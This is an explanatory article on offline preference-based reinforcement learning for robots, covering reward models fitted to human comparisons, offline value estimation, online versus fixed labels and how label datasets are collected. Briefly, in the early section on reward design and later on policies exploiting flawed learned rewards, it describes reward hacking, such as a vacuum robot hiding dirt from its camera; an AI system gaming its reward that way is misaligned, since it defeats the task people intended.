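# Offline preference feedback in robotics: learning from fixed datasets of human judgements

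## How a robot learns from recorded comparisons

Offline preference feedback uses only recordings to teach a robot what people want. People watch pairs of clips of a robot at work and mark which clip shows the better behaviour. A learning algorithm turns those marks into a rule for acting, and the robot makes no new attempts while the algorithm runs. The method combines two older lines of research: preference-based reinforcement learning, which replaces a hand-written score with human comparisons, and offline reinforcement learning, which trains a robot from stored data. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that researchers often use "preference-based reinforcement learning" and "reinforcement learning from human feedback" interchangeably, although the second term increasingly covers other kinds of feedback, such as corrections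 and ratings.

Learning from a fixed dataset is appealing in practice because trial and error on a physical robot is slow and sometimes dangerous, and recordings of earlier work may already exist.

### Placing a plate

Take a robot arm that has to put a plate in a dish rack. At each moment the arm and its surroundings are in some *state* $s$: the angles of the joints, the position and speed of the plate, perhaps the force on the gripper. The robot then issues an *action* $a$, here a motor command, and a new state follows. The full sequence from one attempt, $\tau = (s_0, a_0, \ldots, s_H, a_H)$, is a *trajectory*, and a short excerpt from it is a *segment*. (A real robot only has observations, such as camera images, and these may leave out part of the state. Much of the literature ignores the difference.)

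A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A *reward function* $r(s,a)$ attaches a number to each step. In the standard formulation, which Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, set out, the aim is a policy with the highest expected total reward:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

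The discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

What the robot learns then depends on $r$. "The plate is in the rack" is fairly easy to write: 1 if the plate sits in a slot, 0 otherwise. "The plate was placed carefully" is much harder, because the designer has to express care in terms of what the sensors measure. If the designer penalises contact force, an arm can avoid the penalty by hovering above the rack forever. A bonus for getting closer to the rack fixes the hovering but may well make the arm rush.

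Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, sort such problems with reward design into four kinds, all of which apply to the plate example. The first is reward hacking, in which the robot collects reward without doing the job. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner that covers up dirt so that its camera no longer detects it. The second is that the reward usually has to guide the robot towards the goal as well as define the goal, and these two purposes can conflict. The third is that some outcomes, such as a smashed plate, should never happen, but standard algorithms can't handle an infinite penalty, so the designer has to pick an arbitrary finite one. The fourth is that the reward has to weigh speed, noise and motor wear against one another, and nobody knows how much each should count.

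A person could instead demonstrate the task. This works for some tasks, but Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that it is hard when the robot has many joints and a body unlike a human one. Comparing two attempts is easier because people only need to recognise careful placement when they see it.

### What a preference label records

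A query consists of two segments, $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$. Christiano's team stored each answer as a triple $(\sigma^1, \sigma^2, \mu)$, where $\mu$ holds two weights that add up to one. If the person prefers the first segment, $\mu = (1, 0)$. If the person judges the segments equally good, $\mu = (0.5, 0.5)$, and the tie stays in the data as evidence that they have similar worth. Labellers could also answer that they were unable to compare the segments, and the team left those pairs out of the data. A labeller might reasonably give this answer when one segment shows the arm reaching for the plate and the other shows it letting go.

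The label does not record how strong the preference was. A gentle placement preferred over a slightly jerky one gets the same label, $\mu = (1, 0)$, as a gentle placement preferred over one that shatters the plate.

To get from these bare orderings to numerical rewards, most work in the field uses the *Bradley-Terry model*, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Let $\hat r$ be a reward model, typically a neural network, and let $\hat R(\sigma)$ be the sum of its predicted rewards over the steps of a segment. The model assumes that

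$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)} + e^{\hat R(\sigma^2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R(\sigma^1) - \hat R(\sigma^2))}}$$

where $\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2$ means that the person prefers the first segment. Only the difference between the totals matters. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

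Training adjusts $\hat r$ so that the probabilities fit the labels. The usual measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss, summed over the labelled pairs in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(\sigma^1, \sigma^2, \mu) \in \mathcal{D}} \left[\mu(1) \log \hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + \mu(2) \log \hat P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1)\right]$$

For example, the reward model might give a total of 1.5 to a clip of a robot placing a plate gently and 0.5 to a clip in which the plate clatters. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a person prefers the gentle clip is $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$. The loss is $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$ if the person prefers the gentle clip, $-\ln 0.27 \approx 1.31$ if they prefer the clattering one, and the average of the two, about 0.81, if they call it a tie.

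The size of the correction depends on the slope of the loss with respect to the difference in totals. This slope is $\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) - \mu(1)$, which is $-0.27$ when the person agrees and $+0.73$ when the person disagrees. An unexpected label therefore pushes the reward model almost three times as hard as an expected one, which helps when the label is right and hurts when it is a mistake. A tie gives $+0.23$, which draws the two totals together.

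A few consequences of this model are easy to miss:

- Adding the same constant to the reward of every step changes nothing when the two segments have equal length. Comparisons cannot fix the zero point of the reward, and Christiano's team simply rescaled their learned rewards to have zero mean and a constant spread.
- The unit of reward has a meaning only through the assumed inconsistency of people's choices. A difference of 1 means 73% agreement and a difference of 2 means 88%.
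- The formula makes errors vanish as the difference grows, but people slip even on obvious pairs. Christiano's team therefore assumed a 10% chance of a purely random answer, which would turn the 0.73 above into 0.71.

Each label also covers a whole segment, but the reward model has to score single steps. One comparison is not enough to tell whether the gentle clip won because of its slow descent or its soft release. That takes many comparisons, including some where the clips differ in only one of those features. Researchers call this the temporal credit assignment problem. Wirth and colleagues thought it especially hard when the two trajectories start from different states, since a person may be rewarding a lucky starting position (the plate already above the slot, say) and not the behaviour that followed. They wrote that they knew of no algorithm that could handle such pairs. But Christiano's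 segments generally started from different states, and training on them still worked in simulation, so the difficulty seems to be more a source of error than a barrier.

### From labels to a policy

The standard method has two stages, reward learning and policy learning, with a scoring step between them. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, lay it out as follows:

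1. Fit the reward model $\hat r$ to the labelled pairs by minimising the cross-entropy loss.
2. Run the fitted model over every step in the dataset, including steps from trajectories that nobody compared, and store its output as that step's reward.
3. Run an offline reinforcement learning algorithm on the dataset, exactly as if the rewards had been there from the start.

The scoring step lets the method work with few human labels. In one simulated maze task, Shin and colleagues fitted the reward model to 15 labelled pairs and then used it to score a million recorded steps. Nearly all of the rewards used to train the policy are therefore extrapolated from a few human judgements. If the model has learned to reward something that merely accompanies careful placement, such as a particular camera angle, the scoring step spreads that mistake through the whole dataset.

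Splitting the work this way also makes reward learning an ordinary supervised learning problem. Kaufmann and colleagues observe that engineers can evaluate the reward model by itself before any policy depends on it. The policy learner can also use unlabelled recordings once the reward model has scored them.

The reward model is trained with the same loss whether or not the dataset is fixed. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference-based learning, states this loss for a generic dataset of preferences and notes that in the online version, the reward function keeps changing while the policy trains on it, because new labels keep arriving. A fixed dataset avoids this problem because the reward model can be finished before policy learning begins, but it also removes the chance to discover errors in the reward model from the policy's new behaviour.

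### Why unseen actions look too good

Many offline reinforcement learning algorithms estimate a value $Q(s,a)$: the total future reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. They learn it by pulling $Q(s,a)$, for each recorded step, towards the target

$$\hat r(s,a) + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$$

where $s'$ is the next recorded state and $a'$ is the action that the *current policy* would choose there. The trouble comes from $a'$. The recordings may contain no example of that action in that state, so the estimate $Q(s', a')$ is a guess by a neural network outside its training data. Some guesses are too low and do little harm, because the policy avoids those actions. Others are too high, and the policy moves towards exactly those, because training pushes it to maximise $Q$. Suppose the plate is five centimetres above the rack. The recordings show only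 slow lowering, with an estimated value of 5. Letting go at that height would in truth be worth about 1, but the network happens to output 7. The policy switches to letting go, and the false 7 then enters the target for the step before, and so on back through the trajectory.

A robot that could practise would drop a plate or two and lower the estimate, but with fixed data nothing corrects it. Levine and colleagues reproduce a 2019 experiment on a simulated running robot, in which the policy's real performance rose with training and then fell sharply. Larger datasets generally failed to prevent the fall, which suggests that the cause is something other than ordinary overfitting to a small sample.

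During training, only unfamiliar actions cause this error. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the targets use only recorded states, so unfamiliar states cause no error until someone deploys the policy. The reward model in the pipeline above also scores only recorded steps. The inflated value for dropping the plate comes from the value estimate, and it can occur even if every recorded step has a sensible reward.

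*Pessimism* is the general remedy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) writes it as a subtraction:

$$\tilde Q(s,a) = \hat Q(s,a) - \Gamma(s,a)$$

The penalty $\Gamma$ is large where there is little data. With a penalty of 0.5 for slow lowering and 4 for letting go, the two actions score 4.5 and 3, so the policy keeps lowering the plate. Some algorithms reduce the values directly in this way, while others keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour instead.

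This reverses the usual approach to uncertainty. A robot that is free to explore often benefits from trying actions it is unsure about, because it learns something whether or not they work. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, notes that an exploring agent creates its own coverage, whereas an offline learner is limited to what the recordings contain and must guard against the gaps. But if everyone who recorded plate placements was clumsy, a policy kept close to their behaviour for safety will be clumsy too, and a better action that nobody tried will look no safer than a disastrous one.

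### How the field got here

According to Kaufmann and colleagues, groups led by Akrour and by Cheng independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011. The early systems were small, often relying on hand-designed features or policies with few parameters, though some ran on real hardware. The survey by Wirth and colleagues describes a 2015 experiment by Kupcsik's group in which a seven-jointed arm learned to hand a bottle to people who were sitting, walking or running, based on which handovers they preferred.

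Christiano and colleagues introduced deep neural networks to this approach in 2017. While their policy acted in simulation, people compared clips of one or two seconds and the reward model kept updating. On eight simulated robotics tasks, policies trained with about 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. They also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, in under an hour, without anyone writing a reward for a backflip. Their system relied on comparisons of new behaviour throughout training, and a variant that used only labels from the start did poorly.

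In *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*, Shin, Brown and Dragan (2021) took both the clips for comparison and the data for policy learning from a stored dataset, so neither stage needed a simulator or a physical trial. They say they "propose and formalize" the problem, which seems fair for the combination of the two stages, though the parts had precedents. Wirth and colleagues had already described computing a policy offline from available trajectories and preferences, and they cited a 2014 method by Akrour's group that drew on a large database of pre-generated samples. Shin's learner also chose which recorded pairs a person should judge, which a completely fixed dataset would not allow.

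### The standard simulated datasets

Most experiments in the field draw on three collections:

- **D4RL**, which Fu (2020), in *D4RL*, introduced for offline reinforcement learning, contains recordings from partly trained policies, hand-designed controllers and human demonstrators, on tasks that include running, maze navigation and control of a robotic hand.
- **Robomimic**, from *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021), contains human demonstrations of varying quality for five simulated and three real manipulation tasks.
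- **Meta-World**, which *Meta-World* (2019) introduced and *Meta-World+* (2025) revised, offers 50 manipulation tasks for one simulated Sawyer arm; it supplies tasks and not recordings, so researchers generate their own data.

D4RL datasets are named for the skill of whatever produced them. For instance, a "medium-expert" dataset is half expert demonstrations and half weaker behaviour (*Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models*, 2026). D4RL's recordings come with true rewards, which preference researchers hide from the learner. They can then replace the human judge with a *scripted teacher*, a program that picks whichever segment has the higher true reward. Shin's group labelled most of its benchmark comparisons this way.

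## What is fixed: offline, pool-based, batch and online feedback

Researchers use the word "offline" for several different arrangements. Christiano and colleagues wrote of "offline reward predictor training" for an experiment in which all the labels came at the start but the policy went on practising in a simulator. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies "fully offline" to methods that request new labels as they learn, as long as the robot makes no new trials. Elsewhere the word means a download of recordings and finished labels that nobody can extend. A finding about one of these arrangements may not hold for another, so it helps to ask four separate questions:

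- Are the trajectories fixed, or do new recordings join the dataset?
- Are the queries fixed, or can the learner put further pairs to a person?
- Are the labels fixed, or can people add more?
- May the robot make new trials while it learns?

The answers can vary independently to some extent. A lab could put the same 100 pairs to a second group of people a year later, which changes the labels but not the queries. It could also add another lab's recordings without its own robot moving at all. Four combinations cover most of the research:

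| Arrangement | Trajectories fixed? | Queries fixed? | Labels fixed? | New trials? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully offline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pool-based | Yes | No, the learner picks recorded pairs | No | No |
| Repeated batch | Only within a round | Only within a round | Only within a round | Between rounds |
| Online | No | No | No | Yes, during training |

Suppose a lab has 500 recordings of an arm placing plates. In the fully offline case, it also has 100 labelled pairs and can't collect more labels. If none of those pairs shows a hasty release, the lab has to train without knowing what people think of one. In the pool-based case, which Shin's group used, a person is still available to label pairs, so the learner can select two recorded releases that nobody has compared and have the person judge them. But the person can only judge releases that are in the recordings.

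The repeated-batch case adds new recordings at intervals. Dong, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters for Batch Online Reinforcement Learning in Robotics?*, describe the cycle for robots that learn from ordinary rewards. They train a policy on an initial dataset, freeze it, let it make a batch of attempts (200 at a time in their main simulated experiments), add these to the dataset and train again. They freeze the policy because training it while the robot is at work is hard to arrange. On a physical robot hanging tape on a hook, three rounds improved the success rate by 30%. The same cycle works with preferences. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) label a robot's attempts between training runs, though their method can also stop after one pass over existing recordings.

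In the online case, the arm keeps practising while people judge its latest attempts, and both the reward model and the policy change as the judgements arrive.

The terms offline, pool-based, batch and online describe a training run rather than a dataset. The clips and answers from an online run can become another lab's fixed dataset after the run ends.

### Cases that cross the boundaries

Some methods fix the labels but let the policy gather new experience. For example, a researcher might download a labelled dataset, fit a reward model to it, and then train a policy against that model in a simulator. This makes sense when simulations are easy to run and people's time is scarce. But it is not fully offline, because the policy can produce behaviour that nobody has judged.

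Simulation also makes it less clear whether the trajectories are fixed. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* introduces Sim-OPRL, a method that learns a model of the environment from the recordings, uses it to simulate attempts, and asks a person for preferences between them. The robot makes no trials, but the person judges clips that are not in the recordings. The method is closest to the pool-based case, but the simulated clips may show things that could not really happen.

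Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PrefO2O*, reuse old labels for a new task and then let the policy practise. People labelled 100 pairs for each of a few source tasks, such as closing a drawer or pressing a button. Nobody labelled anything for the target task, such as opening a door. Instead, a program labels pairs of clips from the new trials in three steps:

1. A neural network trained on the source tasks converts each pair into a short list of numbers that describes how its two clips differ.
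2. Optimal transport, a mathematical technique for matching two sets of points, links each new pair to the old pairs that play a similar role in their own set.
3. The old pairs vote with their human labels, and stronger links carry more weight.

Each machine-made label also gets a confidence weight. If 70% of the linked weight favours the first clip, 20% the second and 10% a tie, the program records a preference for the first clip with a vote confidence of 0.7. It then multiplies this by a second factor, which is smaller for pairs that look unlike the source data, as measured by the network's reconstruction error. An error twice the average for source pairs gives a factor of $e^{-2} \approx 0.14$, so the label counts about a tenth as much as a fully trusted one.

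In simulation, policies trained this way matched or beat policies trained on target-task labels derived from the true reward. Wang's team also ran the policies on a physical Kinova arm, which stacked cubes in 7 of 10 trials and completed a pick-and-place task in 6 of 10. PEARL, an earlier method that matches raw states and actions, succeeded in 2 stacking trials and 1 pick-and-place trial.

In PrefO2O, the set of trajectories grows as the robot makes new trials in simulation. The human labels stay fixed, while a program adds labels of its own. No person sees what the policy does on the new task, so if it starts slamming the door and nothing in the source tasks resembled slamming, the old labels contain no judgement to transfer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that transfer to tasks where people care about something absent from every source task remains an open problem.

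At the other extreme, a person can guide a robot live. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, had someone watch a Franka arm while it learned and take over with a hand controller when it was about to do something bad, such as hitting a bell from the side instead of pressing it from above. Each takeover produces a comparison in which the person's action is preferred and the action the policy had just proposed in the same state is rejected. The robot never carries out the rejected action. Training pulls the policy towards the preferred action and away from the rejected one, and the pull weakens once the policy's own choice has as high an estimated value as the person's.

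This arrangement is online by all four questions, but the person chooses the query by deciding when to step in, whereas in clip comparison the learner chooses it. The robot also learns from a reward it receives when it completes the task, as well as from the preferences. When Mo's team removed the part of training that uses this reward, success at pressing the bell fell from 100% to 34%. With both parts in place, the arm pushed a ball to its goal in 70% of unassisted trials, against 46% for the best of five other methods. On a harder task with a sandbag, the lead was negligible, at 68% against 66%. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) also turns interventions into preferences, on five real-robot tasks.

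A lab could save these takeovers and use them later as a fixed dataset, but they would become outdated as the policy changed, because each one records a person's objection to the policy as it was at that moment. Mo and colleagues faced this problem even during live training. To decide how strongly to correct the policy, they compare the person's action with a fresh action from the current policy, because the stored one may no longer be what the policy would do. An offline learner can also draw a fresh action, but it can't find out whether a person would still object.

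### How online querying exposes errors

Christiano's system shows most clearly what online querying adds. Three processes run side by side:

1. The policy acts, and training adjusts it to collect more predicted reward.
2. The system picks pairs of segments from this new behaviour and sends them to a person.
3. The reward model refits to all the comparisons so far, and the policy continues with the updated rewards.

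Suppose that early clips of the plate-placing arm contain no dropped plates, and that the reward model has learned to associate fast downward motion with success. It would give a drop a total reward of 3 and a gentle placement a total of 1. This error is harmless at first because the policy has never dropped a plate. But training pushes the policy towards behaviour that scores well, so the arm eventually starts dropping plates.

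Now a clip of a drop can appear next to a clip of a gentle placement. The drop's total is higher by 2, so the reward model predicts an 88% chance that the person prefers the drop. The person prefers the gentle placement, and because the model gave that answer a low probability, training on it sharply lowers the drop's total and raises the other. A few more such answers should bring the score of a drop below that of a gentle placement, and the policy goes back to lowering the plate.

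A policy that maximises a learned reward in effect searches for behaviour that the reward scores too highly. With online querying, a person judges the behaviour it finds. If the labels are fixed and include no drops, the reward model's loss can be close to zero while it still gives a drop a score of 3.

The timing of labels matters too. On the simulated robotics tasks, Christiano's team collected a quarter of the comparisons from an untrained policy, then gradually reduced the labelling rate, reaching half the original rate after two million steps. This balanced the need for a decent reward model early on against the need to save labels for behaviour that would only appear later in training. On Atari video games, they trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that judgements of old behaviour would not outweigh judgements of new behaviour.

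### The 2017 experiment with early labels

To find out how much this loop contributes, Christiano and colleagues tested a variant without it, which gathered all its queries at the beginning of training. A scripted teacher answered the queries for both this variant and the full system. Their label budgets were close to equal. Each received 700 labels on the simulated robotics tasks, while on the Atari games the variant received 5,000 early labels and the full system received 5,500 spread over training.

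The variant performed poorly. In Pong, where a player scores by hitting the ball past the opponent's paddle, the policy trained on early labels sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events indefinitely. The team attributed the poor performance to changes in the policy's behaviour during training, which mean that a reward model fitted to early behaviour captures only part of the true reward. This fits the Pong result, because a policy that plays almost at random misses the ball most of the time, so its early clips probably show many lost points and very little scoring.

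The team concluded that human feedback in general needs to be "intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically". The experiment doesn't support so broad a claim, because only the labels were static. The policy trained freely in the simulator, with no pessimism to keep it near the labelled behaviour. The labelled clips also came from the start of training, whereas a recorded dataset may include skilled attempts. For both reasons, a fully offline learner could do better than this variant.

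A fully offline learner could also do worse than the variant. The variant's policy learned from real practice what its actions led to, so it would soon have corrected a wildly optimistic guess about an untried action. An offline learner has to cope with such guesses as well as a flawed reward model. The experiment is best read as a test of fixed labels combined with online policy training, and it gives clear evidence that early labels alone are not enough in that setting.

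### When online queries miss the current policy

The benefit of online querying depends on people seeing what the policy does now, and many online systems don't ensure this. They draw query clips from a replay buffer, a store of everything the robot has done. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the chosen clips often show behaviour the current policy would hardly ever produce, which they call *query-policy misalignment*.

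Hu's team first demonstrated it with a point that must cross a flat square from one corner region to the opposite corner. The learner had eight queries, each on segments of five steps. The team ran PEBBLE, a widely used online method, with three ways of choosing segments: at random, by the disagreement among several reward models, and from the most recent attempts only. The first two mostly selected segments away from where the current policy was going. Using recent segments led to much faster learning, even though a reward model trained on them may be less accurate over the whole square.

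An error bound in the same work gives the intuition. Let $d^\pi$ be the distribution of states and actions that the current policy $\pi$ visits. Suppose that on this distribution the learned reward $\hat r$ differs from the true reward $r$ by at most $\epsilon$ on average, and that the fitted value function $\hat Q$ differs by at most $\alpha$ from the exact values under $\hat r$. Then

$$\left\| Q^\pi_r - \hat Q^\pi_{\hat r} \right\|_{d^\pi} \le \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha$$

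where the left side is the average error in the policy's estimated value. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an average reward error of 0.01 per step can grow into a value error of 1. Reward errors in places the policy never visits do not appear in the formula at all. (The derivation assumes that one more step leaves $d^\pi$ unchanged, which is not generally true of a robot on its way somewhere. Hu and colleagues present the bound as an aid to intuition.)

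The full method, QPA, draws queries only from recent trajectories, the last ten on most tasks. It also trains the value function more often on recent experience and cuts each labelled pair into many shorter ones. With 100 labels on a simulated walking task, QPA scored 803, against 389 for PEBBLE and 949 for training on the true reward. The manipulation results are much less decisive. With 3,000 labels on a drawer-opening task, success rose from 58% to 65%, but both methods varied by more than 40 percentage points between runs. In a separate test on three locomotion tasks, changing only the choice of clips still gave a large improvement, so the gain there doesn't depend on the other two changes.

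Staying close to the current policy also has a drawback, because clips from one policy tend to look alike. *DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2026) attributes the low efficiency of many preference queries to the limited variety of trajectories from a single policy. *PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2026) reports that existing methods often settle early on policies that satisfy only a narrow part of what people prefer. It trains a varied population of policies instead, which gives the labeller pairs that are easier to tell apart. It also finds that existing methods deteriorate substantially when labellers make mistakes on similar clips. Hu's experiments could not have revealed this problem, because a scripted teacher answered every query correctly from the true reward, even when the clips were alike.

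Misalignment is harder to repair when the data are fixed. A fully offline learner can't replace old clips with new ones, as an online system can, so it has to rely on labels made before its policy existed. However, a fixed dataset with recordings from several sources may be more varied than anything a single policy would produce.

### What a fixed dataset offers in return

The most obvious advantage of offline feedback, which Shin and colleagues stress, is safety during training, because no one has to supervise a robot learning by trial and error. A live system like OHP-RL needs someone at the controls to stop the arm before it does damage. But the advantage ends with training. The finished policy's first run on a real arm is still a trial, and any undetected error in the reward model carries over into the policy.

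People labelling a fixed dataset can also take breaks without affecting what the policy learns. Christiano's contractors, who labelled clips while the policy was training, signed up for time slots in a spreadsheet, and their instructions told them to wait a minute if the server ran out of clips. When one contractor departed from the usual labelling schedule, progress on a simulated hopping robot became irregular. The team also suspected that uneven labelling on the Atari games had concentrated the labels on a narrow range of behaviour.

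Offline feedback doesn't necessarily mean less work for the people who give it. *SPLC* (2026), on robots that move through crowds, attributes the interest in offline methods to the burden of continuous querying. It notes that even offline, people often struggle to provide enough accurate labels, so it generates labels automatically from evaluation criteria instead. Offline feedback saves work mainly by reusing the same data.

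Recordings can serve purposes they were not made for. In an example from Shin and colleagues, a person compares recordings of a robot travelling between random points to teach it to circle anticlockwise. Labels can also be reused. *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) released crowdsourced feedback for 30 tasks, covering about 15 million recorded steps. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) and *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both reuse human labels for simulated locomotion that Kim's group published in 2023.

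Shared labels make experiments easier to compare. In an online study, two algorithms produce different behaviour, so people see different clips and give different answers. One algorithm may perform better because its clips happened to be more useful or its labeller was more careful. Yuan and colleagues note that the experimental set-up and the number of annotators can cause large differences in final performance. With a fixed dataset, every algorithm trains on the same answers, including the same mistakes, so results can be consistent across many papers and still be wrong about what people want.

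### Comparisons at equal label budgets

Few studies compare offline and online feedback directly with the same number of labels, so it is unclear how much performance is lost in exchange for these advantages. Christiano's 2017 experiment remains one of the cleanest tests of label timing, but all its policies trained online. Hu's comparisons also use equal numbers of labels, though all the methods are online.

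More recent work comes close to answering the question but doesn't settle it. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) tests one method both offline and online. Its online experiments, on five Meta-World tasks, compare the method with PEBBLE, another online learner, using label counts based on PEBBLE's. In simulation, PrefO2O did at least as well as an online learner with labels on the target task, but it started with a pretrained reward model and later made its own labels, so its success can't be credited to fixed human labels alone.

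*Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* compares two offline approaches with an online one, PbOP, on tasks that include D4RL environments and a sepsis simulation. The clearest finding is that Sim-OPRL, which collects preferences on simulated attempts by promising policies, consistently reached better returns than Shin's pool-based method, with far fewer queries. This suggests that asking about relevant behaviour can provide some of its benefit without new trials, provided that the learned model of the environment is good enough to simulate them.

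Giving offline and online learners the same number of labels would not make the comparison fair. An online learner that asks 500 questions also collects thousands of new attempts, which improve its value estimates whether or not anyone labels them. A fair experiment would have to vary labels and attempts separately, giving some learners new labels but no new attempts and others new attempts but no new labels. It would also have to start from recordings of different quality, because an offline learner trained on early labels from a poor policy, as in the Pong experiment, is much easier to beat than one trained on labels from a dataset that already contains good attempts.

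## Collecting the labels: who judges, what they see and what it costs

Anyone who trains on a fixed preference dataset inherits its creators' decisions about where to cut the recordings, which camera view to show, what to tell the labellers and which answers to discard. Researchers who collect labels during training can reword a bad question partway through, but those who use a fixed dataset have only the answers to the original wording.

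### Cutting and showing the clips

A lab that wants people to compare recordings of a robot first has to decide how much of each recording to show. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) used three-second clips of 100 steps. For the Uni-RLHF dataset, Yuan and colleagues used four seconds for walking robots and mazes, a little over three for robotic hands and simulated driving, and two for Atari games.

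A short clip ties the judgement to a few steps, which makes it easier to tell which ones mattered. But it may end just before the plate lands, leaving the labeller to guess how it landed. A longer clip shows the landing but spreads one label over many more steps.

The position of the cut matters too, because operators often keep recording after the task is finished, and a clip from the end may show only a motionless arm. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *ROBOMETER* when they merged robot videos from many laboratories. They looked at ten recordings from each source, marked the frame where the task was complete, and usually set the cut-off at 80% to 95% of the recording's length. This took about two minutes per source.

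The two clips in a pair should also be equally long. Otherwise a model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality, which is why Liang's team reduced every video to eight frames. In the Bradley-Terry model, unequal lengths would also make the comparison depend on the reward's arbitrary zero point.

The camera view limits what a labeller can judge. Liang's team left out the wrist-camera videos from one dataset because their narrow view often missed the object the arm was handling. For another dataset, they kept only views that showed the whole scene and matched the instruction's use of "left" and "right", since a camera on the far side of the table swaps the two. The same tests would be useful to a lab that collects human labels.

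The labeller and the reward model may also receive different information. In most simulated tasks, the person watches a rendered video while the reward model receives joint angles and speeds. If the person objects to something that these numbers leave out, the model can't learn what caused the objection. On a real arm with a force sensor, the model may have information that the person lacks. A hard impact may look gentle on video, and a model trained on labels from that video then learns that the impact doesn't matter.

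Cutting clips at random also produces many pairs in which the two clips show different stages of a task. Yuan's instructions favour the clip from the later stage. In the hammering task, a clip with the nail fully in ranks above one with the hand still driving it. In the pen-turning task, a clip with the pen pointing the right way ranks above one with the pen still turning.

Such rules help the reward model learn to recognise progress, because they rank a driven nail above a half-driven one. They help much less with skill, because they also rank a hand resting beside a finished nail above a hand hammering an unfinished one perfectly. To learn about skill, the model needs pairs from the same stage of the task, so a person or a program first has to mark where each stage begins.

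### Instructions, ties and free judgement

Kim's team and Yuan's both wrote criteria for each task rather than simply asking people which clip they liked. Their criteria for the simulated walker are nearly the same. The robot should travel as far to the right as possible without wasting energy. A robot that is about to fall or walks on one leg loses even if it travels farther. If both robots walk normally, the one that travels farther wins.

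Yuan's instructions for judging driving include numerical thresholds. In two of the three scenarios, reaching the finish and avoiding collisions come first. After that, annotators should prefer a car whose average speed is more than 3 metres per second higher. If neither car is that much faster, they should prefer the one that kept to the target lane.

A stated criterion helps labellers agree and gives the lab something to check their answers against, but the labels then mostly record what the person who wrote the criterion cares about. Labellers judging freely could notice things that person forgot, such as a loud scrape as the plate goes in, but they would weigh such things differently, and the dataset would contain more contradictions.

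Some criteria are so explicit that they hardly need human judges. For the door-opening task, Yuan's labellers preferred the clip with the wider door angle or, if the angles were equal, the faster opening, and a simulator can measure both. People contribute more when a criterion includes behaviour such as "walking abnormally", which is easy to recognise but hard to write as a formula.

A lab can also ask for a separate judgement on each attribute of a movement. For one simulated walker, Yuan's labellers compared each pair of clips on five attributes: speed, stride, leg preference, torso height and how human the movement looked. The team trained a policy that could aim for a chosen level of each attribute, then asked five people to pick the most and least human-like of three videos without knowing the settings. All five correctly picked the most human-like video, and four correctly picked the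 least. The test was very small, but it suggests that labels can capture a quality as vague as "human-like" if labellers are asked about it directly.

How ties are recorded affects what the reward model learns. Christiano's labellers had separate answers for a tie and for a pair they couldn't compare, whereas Kim's and Yuan's had one middle option for both. When a labeller chose the middle option because they couldn't decide, the label still entered the data as a tie. If one clip was much better but the camera angle hid the reason, training on that label wrongly draws the two clips' scores together.

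Yuan and colleagues point out that their format could also store a weak preference, for example as weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Their labellers had only three options, so the released comparisons don't show which preferences were weak.

### Researchers and crowd workers as labellers

The two datasets differ most in who labelled the clips. Kim's team did it themselves. They argued that robot control needs feedback from people who know the field, that training outsiders takes a lot of effort, and that answers from crowdsourcing platforms can be noisy. Yuan's team deliberately chose non-experts, paying about 100 people aged 18 to 45 from many professions, none of whom had worked on robotics or reinforcement learning.

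| | Kim and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers | The researchers | About 100 paid crowd workers |
| Scope | 12 datasets: mazes, locomotion, manipulation | 30 tasks: also driving and Atari games |
| Queries per task | 100 to 1,000 | 2,000, and 4,000 for the five-attribute walker |
| Possible answers | First, second, neutral | First, second, equal |
| Quality control | The labellers' own expertise | Worked examples, test questions, revised instructions |

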